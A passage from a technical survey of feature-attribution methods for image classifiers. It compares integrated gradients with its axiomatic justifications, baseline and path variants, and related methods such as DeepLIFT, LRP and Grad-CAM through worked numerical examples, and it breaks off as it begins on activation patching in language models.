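Their counterexample is the output x₁ · x₂ with the baseline (0, 0) and the input (1, 0). The path goes from (0, 0) to (0, 1), then to (1, 1) and finally to (1, 0). The output stays at 0 on the first segment, rises to 1 as x₁ increases on the second, and returns to 0 as x₂ decreases on the third, so the attributions are 1 for x₁ and −1 for x₂. This method satisfies all four axioms, but it isn't a monotone path method or an average of such methods, because these can't produce a negative attribution when the output never falls as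 an input rises. The result is also absurd, since x₂ has the same value in the input as in the baseline. Lundstrom and colleagues found the same gap in two later uniqueness claims, both from 2020, and left open whether a method that uses no paths could satisfy the four axioms.

They repaired this step by adding an axiom, non-decreasing positivity, under which no attribution may be negative if the score never falls as features move from the baseline towards the input. For smooth functions, the methods that satisfy this axiom together with completeness, linearity and Sensitivity(b) are exactly the averages of monotone path methods. The proof adds a linear function steep enough to make the score non-decreasing, applies Friedman's theorem to the sum, and then subtracts the linear part. The result extends to ReLU networks under some conditions on where the paths meet the kinks.

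The claim about symmetry fails for a different reason. Lerma and Lucas observe that the axiom applies only when two features have equal values in the input and equal values in the baseline. A method can therefore use a straight line in those cases and a curve in all others. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn give a simple path of this kind for inputs between 0 and 1:

γᵢ(t) = x′ᵢ + (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · t^((xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²)

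For the output x₁ · x₂ with a baseline of zeros, this path is straight when the input is (1, 1) and gives 1/2 to each feature. When the input is (1, 0.5), the path is curved and gives 0.4 and 0.1, whereas integrated gradients gives 0.25 to each. Both methods preserve symmetry as the axiom defines it. Lerma and Lucas call their counterexample artificial and see no reason to give up straight lines without a justification. But the counterexample does show that the axiom alone can't justify using straight lines.

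### Four repaired characterisations

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn prove that each of four sets of requirements leaves integrated gradients as the only method.

| Methods considered | Requirements |
|---|---|
| Single monotone paths | Symmetry preservation and affine scale invariance |
| All methods with a baseline | Linearity, completeness, non-decreasing positivity, affine scale invariance and proportionality |
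| All methods with a baseline | Linearity, completeness, Sensitivity(b), non-decreasing positivity and symmetric monotonicity |
| All methods with a baseline, for smooth functions | A rule for dividing products of powers, and continuity |

Affine scale invariance requires the attributions to stay the same when a programmer changes an input's units, such as from Fahrenheit to Celsius, and adjusts the network to match. This forces a path method to use the same shape of path for every input and baseline, which rules out the curved path above. Integrated gradients also passes the test that Kindermans and colleagues set for gradient × input, as long as the user shifts the baseline along with the pictures.

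Proportionality requires each attribution to be proportional to its input when the output depends only on the sum of the inputs and the baseline is zero. For (x₁ + x₂)³ at (1, 3), integrated gradients divides the output of 64 into 16 and 48, while the Shapley value divides it into 19 and 45. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn admit that this axiom makes more sense for investors than for a network's inputs.

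Symmetric monotonicity requires that if one output is nowhere more sensitive to feature i than another output is to feature j, then the attribution to i per unit of change in i must not be larger than the attribution to j per unit of change in j. The final row of the table describes integrated gradients more than it justifies the method, because its premise is how integrated gradients divides a product such as x₁¹⁰⁰ · x₂.

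Sarpong and Commey think the agreement between these results strengthens the case for integrated gradients, but they object that each characterisation fixes the class of methods and the path in advance. The objection holds for the row that considers only single paths. The other three derive the straight line from the requirements instead of presupposing a path. All four presuppose a baseline, and none of them helps to choose it. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn themselves doubt that there is a single best method, and suggest using the more unusual axioms to decide where integrated gradients is suitable.

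### Whether a user should want these axioms

Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, argue that the standard axioms are too restrictive, because they push every method towards gradient × input. Completeness and Sensitivity(b) fix the attributions for any function of a single feature: that feature gets the whole change and the others get 0. By linearity, the attributions for any linear function are then the weights times xᵢ − x′ᵢ. Every smooth score is the sum of a linear function, which touches it at some chosen point x₀, and a remainder. Its attributions must therefore be

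aᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∂S/∂xᵢ(x₀) + (the attribution of the remainder)

They bound the size of the remainder's attributions by L · d · M / 2, where d is the number of features, M is the greatest curvature of the score, and L limits how much the attributions can change when the score changes slightly. They suggest that faults of gradient × input, such as tracing the edges in a picture, may carry over to every method that satisfies the axioms.

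The decomposition is correct, but the bound doesn't support such a broad conclusion. No finite L exists for integrated gradients. For example, adding 0.01 · sin(10,000 · (x₁ − x₂)) to a score never changes it by more than 0.01, but on the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1) it adds 100 to the attribution of x₁ and subtracts 100 from that of x₂. This is also a weakness of integrated gradients, because a ripple too small to affect any decision can dominate its map. The curvature M also has no limit at the kinks of a ReLU network. Taimeskhanov and Garreau propose smoothing the kinks, but the bound grows without limit as the smoothed network approaches the real one.

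The earlier examples are also evidence against the conclusion. For the saturating function f at x = 2, the axioms require an attribution of 1, but gradient × input gives 0. For min(x₁, x₂), integrated gradients and the Shapley value satisfy the same three axioms but assign half of the credit to different inputs. So these axioms are too weak to force similar attributions on strongly non-linear functions. Methods may still give similar maps on trained networks, but that depends on the networks.

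Taimeskhanov and Garreau keep only linearity and build attributions from simple functions that are 1 inside a box and 0 outside it. In one version, a feature's attribution is the average output when that feature keeps its value and the others vary over their full ranges. For inputs between 0 and 1 and the output S = x₂, this gives x₁ an attribution of 1/2, although x₁ has no effect on the output. Few users would accept that in a heat map, so Sensitivity(b) seems worth keeping.

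The case for the other axioms depends on what the user wants to know. Sundararajan and colleagues consider completeness clearly desirable when the output is a quantity that matters in itself, such as an insurance premium. It matters less when the network only has to pick the top label. Implementation invariance suits a user who asks how the output depends on the pixels, but it requires the same explanation for any two networks that compute the same function. An engineer who asks which internal steps produced the output might want different explanations if the networks compute that function in different ways.

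## How the baseline and the path change the answer

Integrated gradients divides the difference between the picture's score and the baseline's score among the pixels. The map therefore explains why the network scores this picture differently from the baseline, so changing the baseline changes the question the map answers. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) counts an explicit baseline as a possible advantage because it makes that question clear.

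### Two baselines, two rankings

Take a score that is high when the first pixel is bright and the second is dark:

S = x₁ · (1 − x₂)

The attributions depend on the baseline. At x₁ = 0.9 and x₂ = 0.2, the score is 0.72. On the line from a black baseline to this input, the derivative for the first pixel averages 0.9, so its attribution is 0.9 · 0.9 = 0.81. The derivative for the second pixel averages −0.45, so its attribution is 0.2 · (−0.45) = −0.09.

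| Baseline | Score at the baseline | First pixel | Second pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black (0, 0) | 0 | 0.81 | −0.09 |
| White (1, 1) | 0 | −0.04 | 0.76 |
| Mid-grey (0.5, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.21 |
| Black and white mixed (0, 1) | 0 | 0.36 | 0.36 |

Every row satisfies completeness, but the black and white baselines rank the pixels in opposite orders. Both rankings are correct. The picture scores higher than a black image because its first pixel is bright, and higher than a white image because its second pixel is dark.

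Sundararajan and colleagues advise choosing a baseline with a score near zero and no signal of its own. The second condition is needed because someone could imperceptibly alter a photograph of a microscope until its score for "elephant" was zero. An attribution relative to that photograph would partly reflect the microscope and the alteration. In the small example, the black and white baselines both meet these conditions, so the advice gives no reason to prefer one over the other.

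Cui and Fan (2026), in *The Neglected Baseline in Model Interpretation*, reject the first condition, that the baseline's output should be near zero. They found that DETR, a network that draws boxes around objects, still produces boxes and class scores for a completely black picture. Box coordinates need not be near zero when no object is present. They think the condition seemed to work for classifiers only because the softmax pushes most probabilities towards zero. They argue that users should choose the baseline based on the input alone, then read the map as an explanation of the difference between the network's outputs for the picture and for the baseline. This is sound advice for class scores too, since they have no natural zero.

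### The blind spot

Because of the factor xᵢ − x′ᵢ, any pixel that equals its baseline value gets an attribution of zero. With a black baseline, integrated gradients therefore gives black pixels zero attribution, as gradient × input does. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) shows a map for "killer whale" that leaves out the black parts of the whale. A baseline of any other single colour has the same effect on pixels of that colour.

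They also give a medical example, in which a network predicts a patient's risk from measurements that include blood sugar, and the baseline sets all measurements to zero. A patient with a blood sugar of zero would be in mortal danger, but the measurement would get no credit for the prediction.

The zero attribution is correct in a strict sense, because a feature that doesn't change between the baseline and the input can't explain a change in the score. But it isn't evidence that the network ignores the feature. A user who suspects that a dark object matters needs a baseline in which that object isn't dark.

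### Blur, noise and training pictures

Sturmfels and colleagues compared several alternatives on Inception V4, an ImageNet classifier. One was the valid picture farthest from the input, which sets each colour value to whichever extreme is farther away. This baseline has no blind spot, but it resembles a negative of the picture and so contains a lot of information about it. Another was a blurred copy of the input, which is closer to what people mean by missing information. But blurring hardly changes a pixel that resembles its neighbours, so this baseline favours edges and fine texture.

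A baseline of random noise doesn't favour any colour. Its values can come from a uniform distribution over the valid range or from a bell curve centred on the input's own values. Where a random value happens to fall close to the input's, that pixel gets almost no credit, which leaves specks in the map. Averaging over many random baselines removes the specks.

Expected gradients, a method that Erion and colleagues proposed, makes this averaging part of the definition:

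aᵢ = E[ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∂S/∂xᵢ( x′ + α(x − x′) ) ]

Here E is the average over baselines x′ drawn from a chosen distribution, and over positions α drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The baselines are usually training pictures. The attributions then add up to the picture's score minus the average score of the baselines, so the map explains why this picture scores higher than a typical one. If black and white baselines are equally likely in the small example, the two pixels get attributions of 0.385 and 0.335.

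Expected gradients requires only one gradient per sample, but its average converges more slowly than the integral for a single baseline. The user must also choose a distribution of baselines. *Local Path Integration for Attribution* (2023) states that the method often overestimates the importance of irrelevant background.

To compare the baselines, Sturmfels and colleagues took 1,000 correctly classified pictures, replaced the highest-ranked pixels and measured how far the class score fell. Training pictures and uniform noise did better than most other baselines. The blurred baseline did equally well when the test replaced pixels with blurred ones, which suggests that the test favours a baseline that represents missing pixels the same way the test does. When they replaced a box around each map's centre of mass, all the baselines did about equally well, and only slightly better than a map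 of random noise. They did not name a best baseline.

### Pictures between the baseline and the input

The points on the line between the baseline and the input are also pictures, and many of them are unlike anything in the training data. They are dimmed copies of the input if the baseline is black, and blends of two pictures, such as a goldfinch and a bridge, if the baseline is a training picture. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* describes the same problem in physical systems, where the line between two realistic states can pass through states that have no physical meaning.

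*Guided Integrated Gradients* (Kapishnikov, Venugopalan and colleagues, 2021) shows how the intermediate pictures on the line from baseline to input can add noise to a map. In one example, the score hardly changed after the first 30% of the line, but the gradient stayed large. The change in the score is a sum over all pixels, so large positive and negative terms can cancel in the total while each still counts towards its own pixel's attribution. These terms might average out along the line if the gradient pointed in unrelated directions from one step to the next, but Kapishnikov and colleagues found that the directions were correlated. Irrelevant pixels can therefore build up sizeable attributions, even though the attributions still add up to the correct total.

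Their method, Guided Integrated Gradients, chooses a path that avoids steep directions where it can:

1. Start at the baseline and compute the gradient.
2. Among the pixels that have not yet reached their final values, pick the 10% with the smallest absolute derivatives.
3. Move only those pixels towards their final values, and credit each with its derivative times its change.
4. Repeat from the new picture until it matches the input.

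In the small example with a black baseline, the derivative starts at 1 for the first pixel and 0 for the second. If the pixels move one at a time, the second moves first, to 0.2, and gets no credit. The first then rises to 0.9 with a derivative of 0.8 and gets the whole 0.72. From a white baseline, the first pixel gets nothing and the second gets 0.72. Moving one pixel at a time removes the small negative attributions, but the ranking still depends on the baseline.

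Kapishnikov and colleagues tested guided paths and straight lines on round trips that started at a picture, passed through two random points and returned to the picture. The picture is then its own baseline, so they argue that every attribution should be zero. Over 10,000 trips on an Inception network, the mean squared error was 1.4 × 10⁻⁷ for the guided path and 5.9 × 10⁻⁷ for straight lines.

They also measured how well the maps separated the regions that people had marked from the rest of the picture, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. This score measures only plausibility. On ImageNet, the guided path raised it from 0.655 to 0.712. On retina scans, the guided path lowered it from 0.833 to 0.619, but forcing the path to rejoin the straight line at 20 points raised it to 0.863. For ordinary integrated gradients, averaging over two random baselines instead of using a black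 one raised the ImageNet score to 0.689 and lowered the retina score to 0.791.

The guided path keeps completeness, both sensitivity axioms and implementation invariance, but it loses linearity because the path depends on the network. If linearity held, adding 2x₂ to the small example's score would add 0 and 0.4 to the attributions, giving 0.72 and 0.4. But the first pixel now has the smaller derivative, so it moves first, and the guided path gives 0.9 and 0.22. The map for an average of two networks can therefore differ from the average of their maps. Kapishnikov and colleagues left this property for further study. Each step also depends on the previous one, so a program can't compute the gradients for one picture in parallel.

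### From blurred to sharp

*Attribution in Scale and Space* (Xu, Venugopalan and Sundararajan, 2020) presents Blur Integrated Gradients, a method that starts from a heavily blurred copy of the picture and gradually sharpens it. At every step, the method multiplies each pixel's derivative by the pixel's change, and it adds up these products over all the steps.

Xu and colleagues chose blurring because it removes detail without creating any. As Gaussian blur increases, peaks of brightness never rise and dips never deepen. A straight path to a black baseline creates no new peaks or dips, but it can deepen existing dips. A straight path to a noise baseline can create new peaks and dips, and the network may respond to them. Xu and colleagues blame this for false marks in a map for "starfish".

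A path from a blurred image to the sharp one also shows the level of detail at which the network recognises something. For "steel arch bridge", most of the attribution accumulated while the image was still quite blurred, as the blur's standard deviation fell from 6 to 3 pixels. For "maltese dog", most of it accumulated as the blur fell from 3 pixels to 0. When the network correctly classified a container as "eggnog", Blur Integrated Gradients highlighted the packaging label, while Grad-CAM and integrated gradients with a noise baseline highlighted the top of the container. The network classified similar containers that had no packaging label as "water jug", which supports the Blur Integrated Gradients map, though only for this case.

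The method is better described as coming with a particular type of baseline, a blurred copy of the picture, although Xu and colleagues present it as having no baseline to choose. The user still has to set the maximum blur, and the attributions add up to the original picture's score minus the blurred copy's score.

The attributions remain linear because the path depends only on the picture, but they no longer preserve symmetry. Two equally bright pixels may fade at different rates if one has bright neighbours and the other has dark ones, so they can get different attributions even if the network treats them alike. Xu and colleagues accept this because the symmetry axiom does not account for where pixels are. A pixel may also brighten and then darken along the path, which can give it an unwarranted negative attribution, as in Lundstrom and colleagues' counterexample.

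*Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) builds the path using singular value decomposition, which splits a picture into layers of decreasing structural importance, and adds the most important layers first. It also describes methods that keep the path within the pictures a generative model can produce, so that the intermediate pictures look realistic. These methods require a second network, whose errors can affect the explanation.

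Even with the path fixed, methods can divide each step's change in score among the inputs differently. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) treats this as a separate choice. Suppose two pixels each rise by 1, with derivatives of 3 and −1, and the score rises by 2. Integrated gradients credits them with 3 and −1. Important Direction Gradient Integration divides the change in proportion to the squared derivatives, which gives 1.8 and 0.2, so the second pixel gets positive credit even though its increase lowered the score.

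### Proposals from 2026

Kamalov, Thabtah and colleagues (2026), in *Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients*, average the attributions over baselines drawn from the line itself. They prove that this equals a single integral along the line in which later gradients count for more. With uniform sampling, the gradient at position α gets the weight α:

aᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ α · ∂S/∂xᵢ( x′ + α(x − x′) ) dα

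The attributions now add up to S(x) minus the average score along the line, rather than S(x) − S(x′). Kamalov and colleagues also prove that the variance due to noise in the gradient falls to a third, and they confirm this on three small functions with artificial noise.

This benefit is doubtful. For a linear model, the weighting halves every attribution but reduces the standard deviation of the noise only to 1/√3, or 58%, of its former size, so the noise becomes 15% larger relative to the attributions. The proof also assumes that the noise at one point is unrelated to the noise at the next, whereas Kapishnikov and colleagues found correlated gradients in real networks. The weighting also gives less weight to the start of the line, where a score rises before it saturates. For f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x) at x = 2, the attribution falls from 1 to 0.25.

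Cui and Fan also criticize methods that use hidden layers for neglecting the baseline. Multiplying activations by gradients amounts to integrated gradients with one step and a baseline of zero activations, but there may be no picture that produces zero activations throughout a layer. Cui and Fan run a black picture through the network, record its activations, and integrate from those to the activations of the real picture.

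Cui and Fan judge a map by its attribution error, the gap between the sum of the attributions and the difference in output. On 5,000 ImageNet pictures, they compared their method with a version of LayerCAM that keeps negative gradients. At the earliest of five stages in VGG, the average error was 0.18 for their method and 9.3 for LayerCAM. At the last stage, the errors were 0.13 and 0.87. They consider this a more objective test than removing pixels or comparing maps with human judgement. But this error, the completeness gap, tests whether the attributions add up correctly, not whether the baseline is a good choice. In the small example, black and white baselines both have an error of zero but rank the pixels in opposite orders.

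*Causal Integrated Gradients* (Michiels, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) allows for features that influence one another. The user supplies a causal graph, such as which genes regulate which others, and each feature gets credit for its effects on later features. Suppose a network's output is x₂, and x₂ is 2x₁ plus a remainder. If x₁ rises from 0 to 1 and x₂ from 0 to 3, integrated gradients gives 0 to x₁ and 3 to x₂, while the causal method gives 2 to x₁ and 1 to x₂. The causal method still evaluates the gradient along the straight line and changes only how the credit is divided.

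The method satisfies completeness but not Sensitivity(b), because it gives x₁ credit although the network ignores it. In a synthetic test, its rankings of features with no causes of their own matched the true causal effects almost perfectly. On blood cells exposed to interferon-β, an immune signal, it ranked the regulating genes that respond to the signal higher than integrated gradients did, though integrated gradients was better at finding the genes whose activity had changed. Michiels and colleagues did not test the method on images, where a causal graph of the pixels would be hard to draw. They describe it as true to the data and not to the model, and unsuited to debugging a network, so it should not be used to find out which pixels a classifier uses.

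### What to report with a map

Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for papers that use attributions. For integrated gradients, a reader needs at least the baseline, the path, the number of steps and the completeness gap.

A user who reports a black baseline should also give the number that stands for black. For random baselines, the user should give the distribution and the number of samples; for a guided path, the number of points at which it rejoins the straight line; and for a blurred path, the maximum blur. The completeness gap is easiest to judge as a share of S(x) − S(x′), so the user should also say whether S is a class score or a probability. A sufficient caption might read "class score, black baseline (0 on a scale from 0 to 1), straight line, 300 steps, gap 1%".

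Adding a second map with a white baseline only doubles the computation. If the two maps rank the main regions differently, the user should publish both and state which baseline the input was compared with in each.

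## When the methods agree and when they differ

For some networks the choice between these methods makes no difference, because they all return the same numbers. The simplest case is the linear score S = w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b. The derivative for pixel i is wᵢ everywhere, so its average along any path is also wᵢ, and integrated gradients gives

aᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · wᵢ

With a baseline of zeros, this is gradient × input. The path no longer matters in a linear model, but the baseline still does.

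### Functions that scale

A broader result covers homogeneous functions. A function is homogeneous of degree d if multiplying every input by a positive number α multiplies the output by αᵈ. The product x₁ · x₂ has degree 2, because doubling both inputs quadruples it. A ReLU network without biases has degree 1.

The derivatives of such a function are homogeneous too, with a degree one lower. With a baseline of zeros, every picture on the line to the input x has the form αx, so the derivative there is αᵈ⁻¹ times the derivative at x. Averaging αᵈ⁻¹ from 0 to 1 gives 1/d, and therefore

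aᵢ = (1/d) · xᵢ · ∂S/∂xᵢ

Suppose that multiplying a network's input by any positive number k multiplies its output by kᵈ. *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks* proves that, for every d of at least 1, integrated gradients with a zero baseline equals gradient × input divided by d. In a ReLU network without biases, d is 1, so the two methods give the same result. For x₁ · x₂, d is 2. At (2, 3), the output is 6, but gradient × input gives 6 to each input, or 12 in total, because it counts the joint effect twice. Integrated gradients gives 3 to each input.

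Halving every attribution would not change a heat map, because the program rescales the colours. The double counting becomes visible when a score mixes terms of different degrees. For x₁ + x₂ · x₃ at (3, 2, 2), gradient × input gives 3, 4 and 4, which ranks x₁ last, while integrated gradients gives 3, 2 and 2, which ranks it first.

Most image classifiers have bias terms, which make gradient × input and integrated gradients differ widely. The same paper measured the average relative difference between the two methods on the ImageNet validation images, then retrained each network without bias terms.

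| Network | Difference with biases | Difference without biases | Top-5 accuracy with biases | Top-5 accuracy without biases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 79.0% | 1.2% | 79.2% | 78.5% |
| VGG-16 | 97.8% | 0.4% | 90.4% | 90.3% |
| A variant of ResNet-50 | 93.8% | 0.0% | 92.6% | 91.1% |

The differences that remain without biases come from approximating the integral with a finite number of steps. Removing the biases reduces accuracy only slightly here. It also means that lowering a picture's contrast scales all the class scores equally, so the top label stays the same, which some users may want. However, the network must give every class a score of zero for an all-zero input. The user also can no longer choose the baseline, because gradient times input matches integrated gradients only when the baseline is all zeros.

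### Two modified chain rules

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) and DeepLIFT are defined by rules for passing a score back through the network, rather than by gradients. LRP starts with the class score and passes it back one layer at a time. In ε-LRP, each unit divides the amount it receives among its inputs in proportion to their weighted activations, and ε is a small number that keeps the denominator of that proportion away from zero. DeepLIFT passes back S(x) − S(x′), the difference between the class scores for the input and a baseline, and each unit divides its amount in proportion to how far each weighted activation has moved from its baseline value.

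Ancona and colleagues prove that both procedures are equivalent to ordinary backpropagation with the derivative at each non-linear unit replaced by another number. Let z be the unit's input for the picture, z′ its input for the baseline, and f its activation function, such as a ReLU.

| Method | Number used in place of the unit's derivative |
|---|---|
| Gradient × input | f′(z), the derivative itself |
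| ε-LRP | f(z) / z |
| DeepLIFT (Rescale rule) | (f(z) − f(z′)) / (z − z′) |

ε-LRP and DeepLIFT use the same weights and sums over paths through the network as the ordinary chain rule. ε-LRP then multiplies the result by the pixel's value, while DeepLIFT multiplies it by the pixel's difference from the baseline.

For a ReLU, f(z)/z and the derivative are both 1 when z is positive and 0 when z is negative. ε-LRP is therefore the same as gradient × input in a network whose only non-linear units are ReLUs. If the network also has no biases, a baseline of zeros makes z′ zero at every unit, so DeepLIFT is the same too. By the result on homogeneous functions, integrated gradients also matches gradient × input under these conditions, so all four methods coincide.

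For example, all four methods give the same attributions for the four-pixel network from the background section, including the wrong sign for the second pixel. Because the methods all perform the same calculation on this network, their agreement doesn't confirm that the attributions are correct.

The equivalence does not hold for other activation functions. The sigmoid function, which maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, has the value 0.5 at z = 0. At z = 0.01, its slope is 0.25, but f(z)/z is about 50. Ancona and colleagues found that ε-LRP concentrated its attributions on a few features in networks with sigmoid units, and they advise against using it in such networks.

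DeepLIFT is close to integrated gradients for a different reason, since (f(z) − f(z′)) / (z − z′) is the average slope of the unit between the baseline and the input. For a network with a single unit, the two are identical. *Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training* (2018) derives the formula for integrated gradients in that case:

aᵢ = (S(x) − S(x′)) · wᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) / Σⱼ wⱼ(xⱼ − x′ⱼ)

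This is also DeepLIFT's Rescale rule. With more layers, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT can give different results, as they did for ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂)). Integrated gradients changes the pixels along a straight line, but the hidden activations generally don't follow one, because units switch on along the way. DeepLIFT treats each layer as if its own inputs moved in a straight line.

The difference is often small in practice. In *Hidden Conflicts in Neural Networks and Their Implications for Explainability*, Dejl, Zhang and colleagues (2023) measured the error when attributions were used to predict the effect of perturbing the inputs of fully connected networks on seven tabular datasets. The errors of DeepLIFT and integrated gradients were within 1% of each other on all seven datasets. Gradient × input and LRP had identical errors on six.

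DeepLIFT fails to approximate integrated gradients when a network multiplies activations together, as the gates of an LSTM (a network for sequences such as text) do. Ancona and colleagues give the example ReLU(x₁ − 1) · ReLU(x₂). At (3, 1) with a baseline of zeros, the output is 2. DeepLIFT, in the form they analyse, leaves the derivative of the product unchanged and gives 2 to each input, for a total of 4. Integrated gradients gives 4/3 and 2/3, which add up to 2.

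### Why no map predicts every removal

A user might hope to add up the attributions in any region of a heat map to learn how much the score would fall without that region. Ancona and colleagues formalized this as Sensitivity-n, which is different from the axiom Sensitivity(a). A method satisfies Sensitivity-n if, for every group of n features, the group's attributions add up to the drop in the score when all n become zero. Occlusion-1, which zeroes one feature at a time and records the drop, satisfies Sensitivity-1 by definition. When n is the total number of features, Sensitivity-n is the same as completeness with a baseline of zeros.

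No method can satisfy both Sensitivity-1 and Sensitivity-4 on the four-pixel network. Sensitivity-1 requires the four attributions to add up to −5, the sum of the separate drops, and Sensitivity-4 requires them to add up to 8.

Ancona and colleagues state that the methods they compare satisfy Sensitivity-n for every n only if the model is linear. Their proof assumes that any non-linear model has two features whose joint effect differs from the sum of their separate effects. This isn't quite right, because S = x₁² + x₂² is non-linear but has no such pair. For this model, Occlusion-1 and integrated gradients both give x₁² and x₂², which correctly predicts the effect of removing either feature or both, while gradient × input gives twice those values. So interaction between features, not curvature itself, stops Occlusion-1 and integrated gradients from satisfying Sensitivity-n for every n. Image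 classifiers have plenty of interaction, so the practical conclusion still holds for them.

They then measured how closely each method's attributions track the drop in the score when features are removed. For each input and each n, they zeroed 100 random groups of n features and correlated the drop in the score with the sum of each group's attributions. They used about a thousand inputs per data set and groups of up to roughly 80% of the features. The networks classified handwritten digits, small photographs, ImageNet pictures and film reviews.

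Occlusion-1 did best for the smallest groups, and its correlation fell steadily as the groups grew. Integrated gradients and DeepLIFT were better suited to large groups and agreed closely with each other, except in the LSTM. In a shallow network that classified film reviews, all the methods were equivalent, and their correlations were near the maximum for almost every group size. That network behaved almost like a linear model, in which each word adds a fixed amount regardless of context.

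For one handwritten zero, integrated gradients gave high attributions to the empty middle of the digit, and Occlusion-1 did not. Ancona and colleagues removed pixels in the order each method ranked them. Removing them in Occlusion-1's order changed the score faster at first, but after about 20 pixels the integrated gradients order had the larger effect. They suggest that no single pixel in the middle matters much, but that several together do. The encoding also contributes to this result. They scaled the digits from −1 for the background to 1 for the stroke, so "removing" a background pixel in the middle of the zero turned it mid-grey and left a faint mark there.

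### From pixels to feature maps

The same product appears in the methods that use hidden layers. Suppose a user applies integrated gradients to the activations of the last convolutional layer, with a baseline of zero activations. The term for feature map k at location p is

Aₖ(p) · ∫₀¹ ∂S/∂Aₖ(p)( αA ) dα

A program that takes only one step evaluates the derivative at α = 1, the actual activations. The result is Aₖ(p) · gₖ(p), and summing this product over the feature maps gives HiResCAM. Replacing gₖ(p) with its average over all locations gives Grad-CAM before the final ReLU. Integrated gradients averages the derivative at one location over many versions of the activations, whereas Grad-CAM averages it over many locations for a single version, so that averaging does not correct for saturation.

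| Method | Layer | Derivative | Multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient map | Pixels | At the input | Nothing |
| Gradient × input | Pixels | At the input | Pixel value |
| ε-LRP | Pixels | At the input, with f(z)/z at each unit | Pixel value |
| DeepLIFT (Rescale rule) | Pixels | With each unit's average slope from the baseline | Pixel value minus baseline |
| Integrated gradients | Pixels | Averaged along the line from the baseline | Pixel value minus baseline |
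| Occlusion-1 | Pixels | Averaged while one pixel rises from zero and the others stay fixed | Pixel value |
| HiResCAM | Last convolutional layer | At the actual activations | Activation |
| Grad-CAM | Last convolutional layer | At the actual activations, averaged over locations | Activation |
| XGrad-CAM | Last convolutional layer | As in Grad-CAM, with more weight on active locations | Activation |
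| LayerCAM | Any convolutional layer | At the actual activations, with negative values set to zero | Activation |
| Integrated gradients on feature maps | Last convolutional layer | Averaged along the line from zero activations | Activation |

HiResCAM estimates the integral in a single step, and the accuracy of that step depends on the layers above the feature maps. In ResNet the derivative is constant, so one step is exact. It is also exact for ReLU layers without biases. VGG's fully connected layers have biases, so HiResCAM only approximates the integral there.

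No such theorem connects a map of activations to a map of pixels. In the four-pixel network, the feature map was 2, 0 and 3, and the weights that followed it were 1, 4 and 2.

| Method | Attributions | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients on the pixels | −1, 3, −4, 10 | 8 |
| HiResCAM on the feature map | 2, 0, 6 | 8 |
| Grad-CAM on the feature map | 4.7, 0, 7 | 11.7 |

The pixel map and the HiResCAM map are both exact integrals and both add up to the class score, but the first divides the score among pixels and the second among activations. The filter subtracts each pixel from its right-hand neighbour, so HiResCAM's 6 for the last activation becomes 10 for the fourth pixel and −4 for the third. Comparing Grad-CAM with integrated gradients on the same photograph therefore combines the effects of at least two differences, the layer and the averaging. Comparing HiResCAM with integrated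 gradients on the feature maps would isolate the effect of averaging along the path.

### How each method divides a joint effect

The remaining disagreements are mostly about features that act together. *A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods* (Deng, Zou and colleagues, 2021) compares methods by writing the score as a Taylor series, a sum of powers and products of the inputs. A term such as x₁² involves one feature, which should receive all of it, but x₁² · x₂ is a joint effect of two features, and the methods differ in how they divide it between those features.

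Each entry below shows the shares of the term that the method assigns to x₁ and x₂, with the series expanded around a baseline of zeros.

| Method | x₁ · x₂ | x₁² · x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | 1 and 1 | 2 and 1 |
| Integrated gradients | 1/2 and 1/2 | 2/3 and 1/3 |
| Shapley value | 1/2 and 1/2 | 1/2 and 1/2 |
| Occlusion-1 | 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 |

Gradient × input gives each feature the term multiplied by that feature's exponent. Integrated gradients gives it that amount divided by the sum of the term's exponents, which is the homogeneity result applied term by term. The Shapley value divides the term equally among its features, whatever their exponents. Occlusion-1 gives each feature the whole term, because removing any one of them makes the term zero.

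Deng and colleagues classify gradient × input and Occlusion-1 as methods that leave out interactions. This classification follows from expanding the series around the input instead of the zero baseline. In that expansion, removing one feature changes nothing else, so the drop in the score contains no joint term. Both expansions are correct, but the one around zero is easier to use because it shows why Occlusion-1 attributions can add up to more than the score.

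Hiding a whole patch counts the joint effects of its pixels once, so the result depends on the patch's size. In an example from Ancona and colleagues, the occlusion map concentrated on the photograph's main subject only when the grey patches were large.

The Taylor account applies to smooth functions, and Deng and colleagues acknowledge that a ReLU network isn't one. Its joint effects come from the kinks, where one feature can keep a unit off and entirely cancel another feature's effect. Dejl and colleagues give the example ReLU(0.9x₁ − x₂), in which x₁ could stand for chest pain and x₂ for pain that worsens with breathing, which makes a heart attack less likely. The output is 0 at (1, 1) and everywhere on the line to it from (0, 0), so gradient × input, ε-LRP, DeepLIFT and integrated gradients all give 0 to both inputs. If x₂ were 0, the output would be 0.9, and the Shapley value reflects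 this by giving 0.45 to x₁ and −0.45 to x₂.

In the fully connected networks that Dejl and colleagues examined, gradient-based methods overlooked such a conflict at 49% of the units on average. Checking for completeness doesn't reveal the problem, since attributions of 0 and 0 correctly add up to an output of 0. The researchers' method, CAFE, reports separate positive and negative scores for each feature, so opposing effects don't cancel out.

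### The same product in language models

Researchers who study language models use this arithmetic to find the parts of a network that produce a given behaviour. Their standard experiment, activation patching, uses two prompts that differ in one respect, such as "The keys on the cabinet" (the clean prompt) and "The key on the cabinet" (the corrupted prompt). They run the model on the clean prompt but replace one internal activation with its value from the corrupted prompt. If this lowers the probability that the model continues with "are", that activation matters for predicting the plural verb.

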